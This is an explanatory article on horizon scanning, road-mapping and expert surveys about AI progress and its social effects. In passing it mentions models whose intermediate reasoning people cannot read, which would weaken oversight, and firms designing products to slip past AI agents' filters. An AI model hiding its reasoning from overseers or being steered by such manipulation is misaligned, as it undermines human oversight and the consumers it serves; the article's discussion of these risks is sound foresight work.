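# Horizon-scanning and road-mapping of AI breakthroughs and their social consequences

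## What horizon scanning and road-mapping are, and why they are applied to AI

Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Road-mapping lays out, in order and often with dates, the steps towards a technical goal. Governments, companies and research centres use both, usually alongside forecasts and scenarios, to prepare for new technology. In artificial intelligence (AI), scanning covers computer hardware, algorithms and scientific ideas, the political and commercial forces that steer research, and the possible effects on society.

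### Four ways of looking ahead

People often confuse horizon scanning with foresight, the wider process of debating possible futures. Cuhls (2020), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, drew on 27 scanning programmes that she and colleagues had examined for the European Commission. The Commission defined horizon scanning as "the systematic outlook to detect early signs of potentially important developments". Scanning comes first and supplies information. Interpreting the findings, choosing priorities and acting on them are later steps that belong to foresight. Cuhls observed that organisations often make too little use of what their scans find.

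During 2025, developers made large gains in mathematics, programming and science with models that work through intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. A new technique of this kind, described in only a handful of papers, can show how scanning differs from the other three activities.

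A scanner who finds papers on a new technique writes a short note on what the researchers did and why it might matter. No one has to believe that the technique will work. The scanner adds the note to a list that helps an organisation decide what to study in depth.

A road-map shows what a technique depends on and what depends on it. For example, a training technique that rewards correct answers might need a model that already writes coherent text and a supply of problems whose answers a computer can check. An AI agent that can complete long jobs might appear later on the map. GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), guidance from the UK's Government Office for Science, recommends marking such dependencies with arrows and including both fairly certain and speculative developments.

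GO-Science assumes that a road-map's owner wants to reach its goal. Its example is the UK government's timeline for self-driving vehicles, which ran from the Law Commission's recommendations in January 2022 to a legal framework in 2025. But people often draw road-maps of AI research to track how far others have progressed towards a goal. They may have no say over the research and may even hope that nobody reaches the goal.

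A forecaster puts a date or a probability on a defined event. For example, a forecaster might have given a 40 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions by the end of 2025. The outcome can be checked, and in this case leading systems did reach that standard. GO-Science uses the word "forecast" more narrowly, for models that project historical trends forward. It warns that these models become unreliable over long periods because they are based on the assumption that the underlying system will go on working as it does now. Forecasts about AI also come from experts, who can allow for a break in the trend but may well miss it too.

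A scenario describes a world that already has the new technique. For example, a scenario might be set in 2031, when developers use most of their computing power to run models and much less to train them, and a regulator's rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Capable systems in this world fall below the threshold, so the rules don't cover them. An official can use the scenario to test whether the rules would still work in such a world, even though its writer doesn't claim it will happen. According to GO-Science, no single scenario will come true, but parts of several probably will.

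The differences between scans, road-maps, forecasts and scenarios matter most when judging their results. A scan has failed if it missed something important, but even a good scan will contain many items that come to nothing. GO-Science tells scanners to include ideas even when they seem irrelevant at first. A road-map is wrong if researchers reach the goal without a step it marked as necessary. Forecasters can measure their accuracy, at least over many forecasts. A scenario that never happens may still have served its purpose if it was coherent and exposed a weakness in somebody's plan.

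### Weak signals and drivers

The handful of papers in the example is a weak signal, meaning an early, ambiguous piece of evidence that something may be changing. GO-Science's glossary describes weak signals as early warning signs "intuitively thought to be significant", so identifying them depends heavily on the scanner's intuition. Hindsight makes weak signals seem easier to recognize than they are, because once a technique has succeeded, the first papers on it look like obvious signals and people forget the similar papers that led nowhere.

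A driver is a force that speeds, slows or steers a development. Investment, regulation and public opinion can all be drivers. GO-Science defines a trend as any visible or emerging pattern of change, and says a trend becomes a driver when it acts on the subject under study. For example, AI companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres. That spending is a driver for a training technique that needs enormous amounts of computation, but has little effect on one that runs on a laptop.

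Drivers that are both important and hard to predict are called critical uncertainties. The pace of AI progress up to 2030 is one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats three courses as plausible: a slowdown, for instance because data or energy runs short; progress at the recent rate; or a dramatic acceleration, for instance because AI systems speed up AI research. Scenarios are usually built around critical uncertainties, because a plan that works on only one of those courses is fragile.

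### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard argument for looking early comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. He argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology, and that these two conditions seldom hold together. At first the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify interfering. By the time the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

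Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but they could not have foreseen the trouble with air pollution or with lead in petrol. Today the trouble is easy to see and the car is very hard to change. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, set the reasoning out as a formal argument, which runs roughly as follows:

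1. People can try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences early or by reacting to them as they unfold.
2. Early prediction fails, because it is unreliable.
3. Late reaction fails, because the technology has become rigid.
4. So the attempt at control fails either way.

Collingridge called the rigidity in the third step "entrenchment". Technologies grow to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, stresses that entrenchment is also political, because by the time regulators act, economic and political interests are committed to keeping the technology.

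Horizon scanning seems aimed at the second step, though Collingridge himself thought such attempts hopeless. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite his dilemma much more often than they engage with the rest of his work. In that work, he is sceptical of decisions that rely on anticipation. He advised making choices that are quick and cheap to correct, and keeping several options open. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Data centres for training AI models have at least the last two of these features. Anyone who cites the dilemma as a reason for horizon scanning is therefore rejecting Collingridge's own solution to it.

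Croy gives a good reason to reject flexibility as a substitute for prediction, or at least not to rely on it alone. Flexibility costs money, and a developer cannot put every resource into finding and fixing mistakes. Deciding how much correction is worth paying for requires predicting how frequent and severe the mistakes are likely to be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Keeping options open also requires prediction, because every decision closes some options and opens others, and the developer needs some idea of which ones will be useful.

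Croy answers this problem by arguing that prediction comes in degrees, so knowledge need not be either absent or too late. People in 1990 could predict far more about the consequences of electric cars than people in 1908 could about those of cars. Where very little is known, he recommends pursuing a varied set of approaches, some easy to reverse, and narrowing the set as predictions improve. The argument shows that controlling a technology takes some foresight, but it cannot show that enough foresight is available in any given case.

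*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of managing environmental and safety risks and finds that the dilemma is real but often manageable. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, when they could build precaution into equipment and routine, as in civil aviation, and when the risk came from research itself rather than from a product already in wide use. They struggled with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and with technological capabilities that are diffuse and loosely defined.

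AI falls on both sides of this division. An analyst could make a decent early estimate of how much electricity a new training technique will use from the number of chips and the hours they run. The technique's effect on demand for junior writers is harder to estimate because it depends on employers, customers and the writers themselves. General-purpose AI, which people adapt to many different tasks, is an especially diffuse and loosely defined technology.

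*Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy that used the Delphi method (repeated rounds of anonymous questions to experts), suggests that the dilemma may be more apparent in AI than anywhere else, because the risks are hard to forecast until companies have deployed the systems at scale. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways to address the dilemma. Governments can keep regulation flexible enough to adapt as understanding grows, or researchers can try to predict, as early as possible, the different futures a technology might bring. If Croy is right, keeping regulation flexible also requires some prediction.

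The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar dilemma, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched, but bad rules can become entrenched too, so acting early is not obviously the cautious choice. Rapid adoption makes the timing harder because it leaves little time between the first evidence of an effect and widespread reliance on the technology. About three years after ChatGPT launched, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week.

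### The Leverhulme project

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, set up a project of this kind to map possible AI breakthroughs and their social consequences. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then Director of Research at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, led the project, and the centre dated his role from 2016 to 2019.

The project covered three groups of developments: breakthroughs in hardware and algorithms; new concepts from fields such as neuroscience and statistics; and political, industrial and public change. The Centre expected these to shape the speed and direction of AI. It tracked them because both the methods for controlling an AI system and the system's effects on society would depend on how it is built and when it arrives. Researchers who want to work on control or social effects therefore need some idea of what is coming before they can choose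 their problems.

If a model writes out intermediate steps, as with the training technique described earlier, its overseers can read and check them, so research on reading those steps is worth funding. Much of that research may lose its value if the next successful design does its intermediate work in a form that people cannot read. Expected dates also matter, because a government can retrain teachers and pass laws at the normal pace if it expects a system in fifteen years, but has to make do with its existing institutions if it expects the system in two.

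The Centre considered ordinary scanning methods suitable but changed them in two ways. The project looked for the greatest disagreements and tried to resolve them by engaging with AI sceptics. It also brought together an unusually wide range of people, including philosophers, historians, ecologists, economists, engineers, legal scholars and industry representatives.

Working with sceptics is more distinctive than mixing disciplines. GO-Science also tells organisers to recruit scanners from varied backgrounds, so the mix of disciplines differs from standard advice mainly in its breadth. When a panel votes on a list of topics, the average score can hide a dispute. Asking why a sceptic and an enthusiast disagree may instead reveal a specific claim that evidence could settle, such as whether a technique will keep improving as developers give it more computation.

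The findings fed into the Centre's other research, particularly on value alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want) and on trust and transparency. Related work continued under a broader theme. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Futures and foresight* page justifies this theme on the grounds that distant possibilities in AI can become pressing quite quickly, and that norms set now may shape the field for a long time. The second reason again concerns entrenchment, this time as an opportunity. Projects under the theme included a scenario tool called Intelligence Rising and a paper by Cremer and Whittlestone on early-warning milestones, which are advances that many later ones depend on.

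Evidence about the future of AI comes in several kinds, which answer different questions:

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Scans by expert panels and software | Which new developments deserve a closer look? |
| Expert surveys and forecasting panels | When do informed people expect a defined advance, and why do they disagree? |
| Measurements of computing hardware | How much computation will developers have, and at what cost? |
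| Measurements of algorithms and capabilities | How much computation does a given result need, and what can current systems do? |
| Road-maps and early-warning milestones | Which steps have to come first, and which would signal more to come? |
| Records of political, industrial and public forces | What is speeding, slowing or steering AI? |
| Scenarios and simulation games | Would a plan still work in a different future? |
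| Studies of social consequences | Whom would an advance affect, and how? |
| Comparisons of past exercises with events | How much trust have these methods earned? |

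## Searching for early signals: expert panels and software

Scanners can easily collect hundreds of possible developments, but it is harder to choose the few that deserve study without just picking the ones they already believed in. In most published horizon scans, a panel of experts makes that choice, and scanners increasingly use software to collect and sort the candidates.

### A panel scan, step by step

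Conservation scientists run one of the best-documented horizon scans. Every year a panel looks for little-known developments that could affect wildlife and ecosystems within five to ten years. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes how 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers carried out the seventeenth scan.

Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, in *Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice*, advise organisers to settle a scan's guiding question, time span, geographical reach and likely users before anyone starts searching. The US Forest Service ran a trial search on "natural resources and the environment", found the topic too broad and narrowed it to forests. "AI" would probably be too broad as well.

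Each conservation panellist then submitted two to five issues, for a total of 96. They searched on their own and asked their contacts by email, on social media and in conversation, consulting about 700 people.

The organisers merged two pairs of near-duplicates and removed six issues about current shifts in funding, which left 88. They removed the funding issues because cuts were already happening and widely discussed. Sutherland and colleagues admit that this may look odd, since the cuts matter a great deal to conservation. A scan's final list leaves out problems people already know about, so it is a poor guide to the most important problems in a field.

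Next, each panellist privately gave every issue a single score from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and potential impact. People tire when they score 88 items in a row, so the organisers sent out the list in three different orders. They then converted each panellist's scores into ranks so that those who scored generously would not count for more than those who scored strictly.

The panel also considered an issue too well known if more than 55 per cent of panellists had already heard of it, and three issues failed this test. Panellists could argue for keeping an issue that was well known or ranked low, and they saved one this way. After these changes, 35 issues went forward.

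Each panellist investigated four or five issues that someone else had submitted. According to Wintle and colleagues, organisers usually give an issue to people who are not experts in it, hoping they have fewer preconceptions. The experts will add what they know in the discussion anyway. The panel met in September 2025, debated each issue and then scored it again in private. It published the 15 issues with the best median ranks.

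Three of the 15 depend on AI. One is running very small AI models on cheap, low-power devices that work without an internet connection. Another is computer chips that process data with light, which could cut the energy AI needs. The third is digital twins, detailed computer simulations of real systems such as cities or the climate.

This procedure is a variant of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. In a classic Delphi study, the experts usually don't meet, and an organiser sends them a summary of the group's answers before each new round. Anonymity makes it harder for senior people to sway the rest, and the repeated rounds let people change their minds without admitting it in public.

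The conservation panel keeps the anonymous scoring and the second round but adds a face-to-face debate, so a persuasive speaker can still sway the others. The organisers limit this a little by not revealing who submitted each issue. Neither version protects against a mistake that all the experts share, so a Delphi panel can converge on something false.

### How discussion changes a ranking

In this example, five imaginary panellists score four issues about AI and will publish two of them. For each issue, the table lists the panellists' scores in the same order and gives the median of the ranks based on those scores.

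| Issue | First scores | Median rank | Scores after discussion | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical chips for running AI models | 800, 750, 700, 820, 950 | 1 | 780, 700, 720, 800, 850 | 2 |
| AI tutors in schools | 700, 600, 800, 650, 900 | 2 | 350, 300, 500, 400, 450 | 4 |
| Laboratories that AI systems run | 500, 400, 600, 550, 300 | 3 | 500, 450, 600, 550, 400 | 3 |
| Models whose intermediate steps people cannot read | 300, 900, 350, 400, 500 | 4 | 820, 900, 750, 700, 870 | 1 |

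In the first round, the second panellist ranks the issue of unreadable models first. Three others rank it last and one ranks it third, so the median rank is 4 and the second panellist's vote does not change it. Average scores would have put the issue third, with 490 points against 470 for the laboratories. The choice of scoring rule can therefore determine which issues the panel keeps.

During the discussion, the second panellist points out how much safety research relies on reading a model's intermediate steps, which nobody else had considered. Another panellist points out that many schools already use AI tutors, so they are less novel. In the second round, the panel ranks models with unreadable intermediate steps first and AI tutors last.

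If the panel had dropped its lowest-ranked issue before the meeting, it would have lost the eventual winner. This is a good reason to keep a generous shortlist and to have a way of rescuing low-ranked issues. It also supports the Leverhulme Centre's approach of looking for the greatest disagreements. An organiser could easily add this to a standard scan by advancing the issues with the widest spread of ranks as well as those with the best median.

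The example makes discussion look better than it is, because the second panellist happened to be right. A fluent speaker with a bad argument could have caused the same swing.

### Who scans, and how

In *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, reviewed 129 technology scans from 2020 to 2025. The groups running the scans ranged from units inside a single government to international initiatives. The report lists advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering among the key technologies, and notes that some groups now use AI to analyse their material. Most of the difficulties it describes involve interpreting early signals. The OECD wants stronger standards and more cooperation between countries so that scans inform policy.

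The German research institute Fraunhofer ISI contributed to that review. For its *Scan of scans* project, it gathered and synthesised 64 openly available technology scans from the same years, and it helped to classify the organisations that produce them. These organisations read one another's reports, so far more scans may mention a technology than have independently identified it.

Wintle and colleagues describe several ways of organising the work. Some organisers invite a panel, as the conservation scientists do, while others openly call for ideas and have a panel choose among them. The US Forest Service has its own people search for signals and tag them in a database. Australian and New Zealand agencies share a scanning network that meets regularly. Singapore's government combines manual and automated scanning with scenarios.

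Exploratory scanning looks for issues nobody has listed yet, while issue-centred scanning watches a known issue for signs that it is growing or fading. Someone who tracks reports of AI agents making purchases, for example, is doing issue-centred scanning, and may learn a lot about agents but miss the next unexpected development.

A scan can also lead directly to a road-map. Antarctic researchers submitted about 1,000 scientific questions, and 75 representatives at a workshop cut them to the 80 most important. A follow-up project worked out what technology, transport and international cooperation the research would need, and surveyed researchers about costs and development times. Sixty experts met to go through the results. Using a scan to set goals and a road-map to work out what they require makes sense when the people doing both want to reach those goals.

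### Panels on the future of AI

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term effects of AI on society. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, co-chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Horvitz (2014) recalls in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the panel had three groups, one on near-term opportunities and concerns, one on more speculative long-term outcomes, and one on legal and ethical questions. The groups worked separately and then met for three days at Asilomar in California.

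The panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and about a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. It suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, described the panellists as leading AI researchers, and scholars from fields such as philosophy and law also took part. Leading researchers know best what current methods can do, but they have also spent their careers on those methods and have an interest in calming public fears about their field. The panellists' scepticism is good evidence of what senior people in AI believed in 2009 but weaker evidence about the risks themselves, particularly since the panel was meant for reflection and discussion and had no forecasting record.

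Horvitz later designed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which began at Stanford University in December 2014. The plan was to assemble a new panel about every five years for at least a century. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone (2018) explain how the first panel worked. Grosz chaired the committee that oversees the study, and Stone chaired the panel.

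The committee had expected several years to prepare. Within months, AI was entering daily life and attracting so much attention that the committee compressed the schedule. It recruited 17 people, mostly AI experts, with some scholars of law, politics and economics. Grosz and Stone concede that the rush left the panel less varied in geography and discipline than they wanted. There was also no time to study the whole world properly, so the report concentrated on North American cities, which put military uses outside its scope.

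The panel examined eight areas of city life, including transport, healthcare, education and employment. For each, it looked back 15 years and forward 15 years, to 2030. It chose topics in a series of online brainstorming sessions, drafted the text in a full-day writing session and revised it repeatedly. It had no equivalent of the conservation panel's two rounds of anonymous scoring.

The panellists also deliberately gave little weight to views they considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic. This helped them write a sober report for the public, but it is risky in a search for early signals, which often look excessive to the mainstream of a field. Grosz and Stone wrote in 2018 that AI capable of making any device more intelligent "remains science fiction", four years before general-purpose chatbots reached the public.

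A second panel published its report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, in September 2021. Smith (2021) announced it in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released*. The computer scientist Mike Wooldridge chairs the panel for the 2026 report. According to Stanford HAI, the university institute that runs the study, each panel returns to the same standing questions. This is probably the most valuable part of the design, since readers can compare answers five years apart to see where experts changed their minds. The project also started the AI Index, an annual set of measurements of AI activity, technical progress and social impact, because a report every five years leaves long gaps.

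AAAI returned to the subject in March 2025 with a report on the future of AI research. Francesca Rossi, AAAI's outgoing president, led the work, which covered 17 topics, according to AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026).

### Scans by public and standards bodies

The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation, asks researchers what their fields might achieve in 5, 10 and 25 years and publishes the answers as an online "radar". GESDA's *Artificial Intelligence* page divides the field into four parts.

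| Part of the field | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Current designs improve, and new ones learn from smaller, more varied datasets | Models combine text with other kinds of information more effectively | Systems show adaptive creativity |
| World-modelling and embodied AI | Simple models of the world work in simulated environments | Agents plan better in open-ended tasks, and robots keep learning | Robots handle objects and explore much as people do |
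| AI for science | Discovery speeds up in data-rich fields such as astronomy | AI is routine in complex simulations and in forming hypotheses | AI systems generate and test theories on their own |
| AI foundations | Models become more robust and show causal reasoning | New ways of representing knowledge replace models that rely on correlation | Models that share human values and democratic ideals become standard |

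GESDA also rates each part for "anticipation potential", which takes into account how significant future advances might be and how much people could usefully do about them. Generative AI gets a limited score because it is mature and its effects are fairly clear. This reasoning is similar to the conservation panel's rule against familiar topics and has the same drawback. A reader who took the score as a measure of importance would pay least attention to the AI that most people use.

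GESDA thinks advances in world-modelling are close to ten years away and very uncertain. It sees AI for science as the area that most needs international cooperation.

The main weakness of these horizons is that few can be checked. Nobody could say on a given day that "adaptive creativity" had arrived. The five-year entry on science is also hard to use, because AI had already sped up some data-rich research. GESDA's own page lists protein structure prediction among the milestones AI had reached by 2022. The entries are more useful as a list of research directions than as forecasts.

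The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, published its first public technology scan, the *Emerging Technology Horizon Scan 2026*, in June 2026. The scan draws on research, foresight analysis and conversations with experts, and the FCA stresses that it contains no predictions. Its three themes are AI that manages people's money for them, fraud that uses AI, and programmable forms of money and assets. The FCA also lists scenario analysis and driver mapping among its methods on its *Emerging Technology Research Hub* page.

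In its money theme, the FCA goes beyond listing new products and describes three stages in the use of AI agents. At first an agent explains and compares products while the consumer decides. Later it recommends specific actions, and the consumer mostly clicks to accept. Finally it negotiates prices and moves money within set limits, and the consumer sees an occasional summary. Firms would then be competing to get agents to choose their products. A dishonest firm might design its products to get through an agent's filters, much as some websites now use misleading designs to steer people.

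The FCA also reports signals of declining AI use, such as the payments company Klarna retreating from parts of its AI customer service. Too few scans do this, because scanners tend to collect examples of a technology spreading and rarely look for companies that tried it and gave up.

The FCA arranged its findings around its existing priorities of helping consumers, fighting financial crime and supporting growth. That makes the scan easy for its staff to use, but the FCA would have been less likely to include a development that fit none of these priorities.

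Scans of AI also date quickly. In *AI Horizon Scanning*, Tambouratzis, Cortês and Liddle (2024) surveyed the field in November 2024 to help a group writing technical standards. They expected no replacement for the transformer, the design behind most language models. Under "selected new initiatives" they described OpenAI's new o1 models, early examples of the step-by-step approach behind much of the progress of 2025. They reported that o1 scored 83 per cent on a mathematics competition, against 13 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o, and cited research questioning whether such models truly reason.

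Tambouratzis and colleagues detected the signal early but placed it among phone features and other product news, so a reader in late 2024 would have had trouble telling which item mattered most.

### Software that sorts documents

Horizon scanners spend much of their time reading irrelevant documents. The NIHR Innovation Observatory at Newcastle University, which scans for new medicines and medical technology, built two tools to reduce this work. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tools work.

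The first tool, SCANAR, searches Google News. The user supplies a file of search queries, and the tool collects up to 100 articles for each one and merges the duplicates, which saves a lot of copying and pasting. It ranks articles first by how high Google placed them in the results, then by how many of the queries found them. Both rules favor articles that are already prominent or match what the user expected, so an odd item is likely to rank near the bottom.

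The second tool, AIDOC, sorts documents of any kind. It works as follows:

1. The scanner marks at least three documents as relevant.
2. A neural network turns every document into a list of numbers, or vector, so that documents with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The tool compares each unread document with up to ten relevant ones. It uses cosine similarity, which for two vectors a and b is a·b / (|a||b|). The value is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions.
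4. The most similar documents move to the top of the list. The scanner reads some of them, marks the relevant ones, and the tool sorts the rest again.

Schmidt and colleagues tested AIDOC on 12 sets of documents from their own scans and four from outside. AIDOC could in theory cut the reading by about 65 per cent while still finding 95 per cent of the relevant documents. With a rule for when the scanner should stop, the saving fell to 20 per cent.

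The gap arises because a team doing a real scan doesn't know how many relevant documents there are. Suppose 200 of 10,000 documents are relevant. Researchers running a test know that total, so they can see that a scanner would reach the 190th relevant document after reading 3,500 documents. In a real scan, the scanner has to keep reading until it seems unlikely that many relevant documents are left. With a saving of 20 per cent, that means reading 8,000. The 20 per cent saving is therefore the better guide to what a scanning team would gain today.

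The ten documents that the scanner misses in this example are a bigger worry. The tool ranks a document lower when it looks unlike the relevant ones found so far. That is usually fine in a medical review, but in a horizon scan the least familiar document may be the most important.

In *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025) examined where AI could help at each stage of a scan. They found it useful for locating sources, summarising text and monitoring large streams of data. They saw a small role for it in deciding what a scan is for, because that depends on an organisation's values and priorities.

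They also tested Microsoft's Copilot in April 2024. When they asked it for types of weak signal that could warn of a disease outbreak, it listed sensible but familiar ones, such as more hospital visits for fever and unusual deaths among birds. They then asked a different question, which signals might predict the spread of a disease beyond the first outbreak, and got practically the same answer. Copilot has changed a great deal since 2024, so the test illustrates the problem better than it measures current systems.

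While preparing for the conservation scan's workshop, Sutherland and colleagues discovered that panellists had used generative AI to write two of the issues. They gave both extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final 15. Little follows from this, because if the panel had picked 15 of its 35 shortlisted issues at random, any given pair would have missed out about a third of the time.

Language models may also be able to judge which experiments will work. In the BrainBench test (Luo et al., 2024), models and neuroscientists chose between two versions of a research summary, one with the real result and one with a plausible false result. The models chose correctly about 81 per cent of the time and the neuroscientists about 63 per cent. A horizon scanner could use such a model to estimate which of several proposed techniques is likely to succeed. Somebody still has to propose the techniques,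 though, and choosing between two given results is much easier than thinking of one that nobody has suggested.

### Software that looks for new topics

Other programs try to find promising research without a person first marking examples. One approach looks for links that researchers have not made yet. The Science4Cast project, which Krenn and colleagues described in 2023, applied this to AI research. They built a network of more than 64,000 concepts from over 143,000 papers, joining two concepts whenever they appeared together in a paper. Programs received the network as it stood on a certain date and predicted which unconnected pairs would later be joined.

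Suppose papers have connected "language models" with "dialogue", "planning" and "translation", and "robot arms" with "planning", "dialogue" and "touch sensors". Language models and robot arms share two neighbours, so a paper that combines them is more likely than one that combines two topics with no neighbours in common. The best programs in the project used carefully chosen features of the network and did better than systems that learned everything from the raw data.

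This method finds new combinations of old ideas, which account for much of research. It cannot predict a concept that has no name yet, because that concept is not in the network. It is also a poor guide to importance, since two topics may be almost certain to appear together in a paper that matters little.

A second approach is to look for fast-growing groups of papers. In the 2010s, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded one such programme, FUSE, which searched scientific papers and patents for signs of emerging fields. The Map of Science, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, groups papers into clusters by how they cite one another. An analyst can look for clusters that are large, recent or growing quickly, and see which countries and institutions produce the work.

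Growth in the number of papers on a technique is a useful signal, because it shows that many researchers have independently chosen to work on it, but it comes late. Suppose a technique appears in three papers in its first year, 12 in its second and 60 in its third. The jump from 12 to 60 is easy to spot, but by then dozens of research groups already know about the technique. The weak signal is the first three papers, which a program can hardly distinguish from hundreds of other small groups of papers that will never grow. An analyst who lowers the threshold to catch those three will have to read all the others too.

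A person who understands the three papers might see why they matter. It therefore makes sense for software to produce a long list and experts to choose from it, provided the experts also see some items the software ranked low.

### How practitioners use AI

The OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight practitioners from 55 countries in mid-2025. About two-thirds used AI in their work, according to the Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). Of these, 69 per cent used it to analyse trends or group material, 63 per cent to develop scenarios and 60 per cent for horizon scanning, so only about 40 per cent of all respondents used AI for scanning.

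Users cited time savings more often than any other benefit. People who used AI for simple tasks, such as collecting and summarising material, said it sped up their work by 10 to 15 per cent. That is far below 65 per cent, as was Schmidt and colleagues' reduction in reading, though the two are different measures. Of those with experience of AI, 43 per cent called it highly useful or essential, compared with 16 per cent of those who had not used it for foresight.

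Practitioners complained most often that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. They also said that AI handled low-probability signals and possible disruptions poorly, because it draws on existing knowledge, and that it relied too heavily on English-language and Western material. These are opinions from members of three professional networks, so they may not represent horizon scanners in general. Nobody tested whether the AI-assisted scans were better or worse than those done without AI.

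The World Economic Forum also found that 93 per cent of private-sector respondents said they had the skills to use AI for foresight, against 53 per cent in the public sector. Respondents may misjudge their own skills, but public-sector staff also face rules on confidential data that keep them from putting internal documents into these tools.

### Research that nobody has published

Panels and software both depend on information that someone has disclosed. Wintle and colleagues point out that an event may take time to appear online, and that useful material is often paywalled, held on internal networks or kept commercially secret. Searchers also need the right keywords, which are hard to choose when the thing they are looking for has no agreed name.

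These limits are especially serious for AI. Companies do much of the leading research and can keep a new training method secret for as long as it gives them an advantage, so outsiders may first learn of it when a product appears. Software that counts papers will then show no growth while a company has hundreds of people working on the method, and may show a decline if researchers leave universities and stop publishing.

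Expert panellists can sometimes pick up signals that have not reached the published literature, for example by hearing about unpublished work at a conference or noticing that several specialists on one topic have joined the same company. Polchar's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* proposes a scanning method for the OECD that adds patents and forecasts from large groups of people to the usual sources. Patents can reveal commercial work that never reaches a journal, although patent offices generally publish an application only about 18 months after the first filing. Organisers could also recruit panellists from AI companies, but confidentiality agreements may stop them from sharing the most interesting things they know.

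## Asking experts: surveys, forecasting panels and structured disagreement

A scanning panel picks developments that deserve attention but seldom says when they will arrive. Researchers who want dates and probabilities usually ask experts for them, in one of three ways. A survey asks many people once. A standing panel asks the same people repeatedly to show how their forecasts change. In a structured disagreement, people with opposing views try to work out which facts would change their minds.

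Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, warned against giving surveys of AI experts too much weight. The questions are often ambiguous, the organisers define expertise narrowly, and respondents get no training in numerical forecasting. Surveys also show that experts disagree, but not why or what would change their minds. Self-selection is another problem, since people with strong views on a subject may be keener to respond.

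### Surveys of AI researchers

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an influential early survey about "high-level machine intelligence" in 2012 and 2013. Their questionnaire, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), defined this as a machine able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of the 170 respondents to an earlier survey came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's. That group was also the most likely to complete the survey. People who choose to work on AGI probably expect it sooner than other AI researchers do.

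Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues started a larger series of surveys in 2016. Their standard, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, conducted in October 2023. The researchers contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Of those they reached, 2,778 responded, about four times as many as in the 2022 survey but only 15 per cent of the total. To limit self-selection, the researchers offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague about the topic. They also checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents, and found nothing that would change the results much.

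Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10 per cent chance within five years, 50 per cent within 20 and 90 per cent within 60. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to the milestone arriving by year t, the group's forecast is the average over all n people:

F(t) = (1/n) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]

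The date in the headlines is the year when F(t), the group's combined forecast, reaches 50 per cent, and it may not match any individual's forecast. If half the group gives a 90 per cent probability by 2047 and the other half gives 10 per cent, the combined forecast for 2047 is 50 per cent, even though nobody gave that figure.

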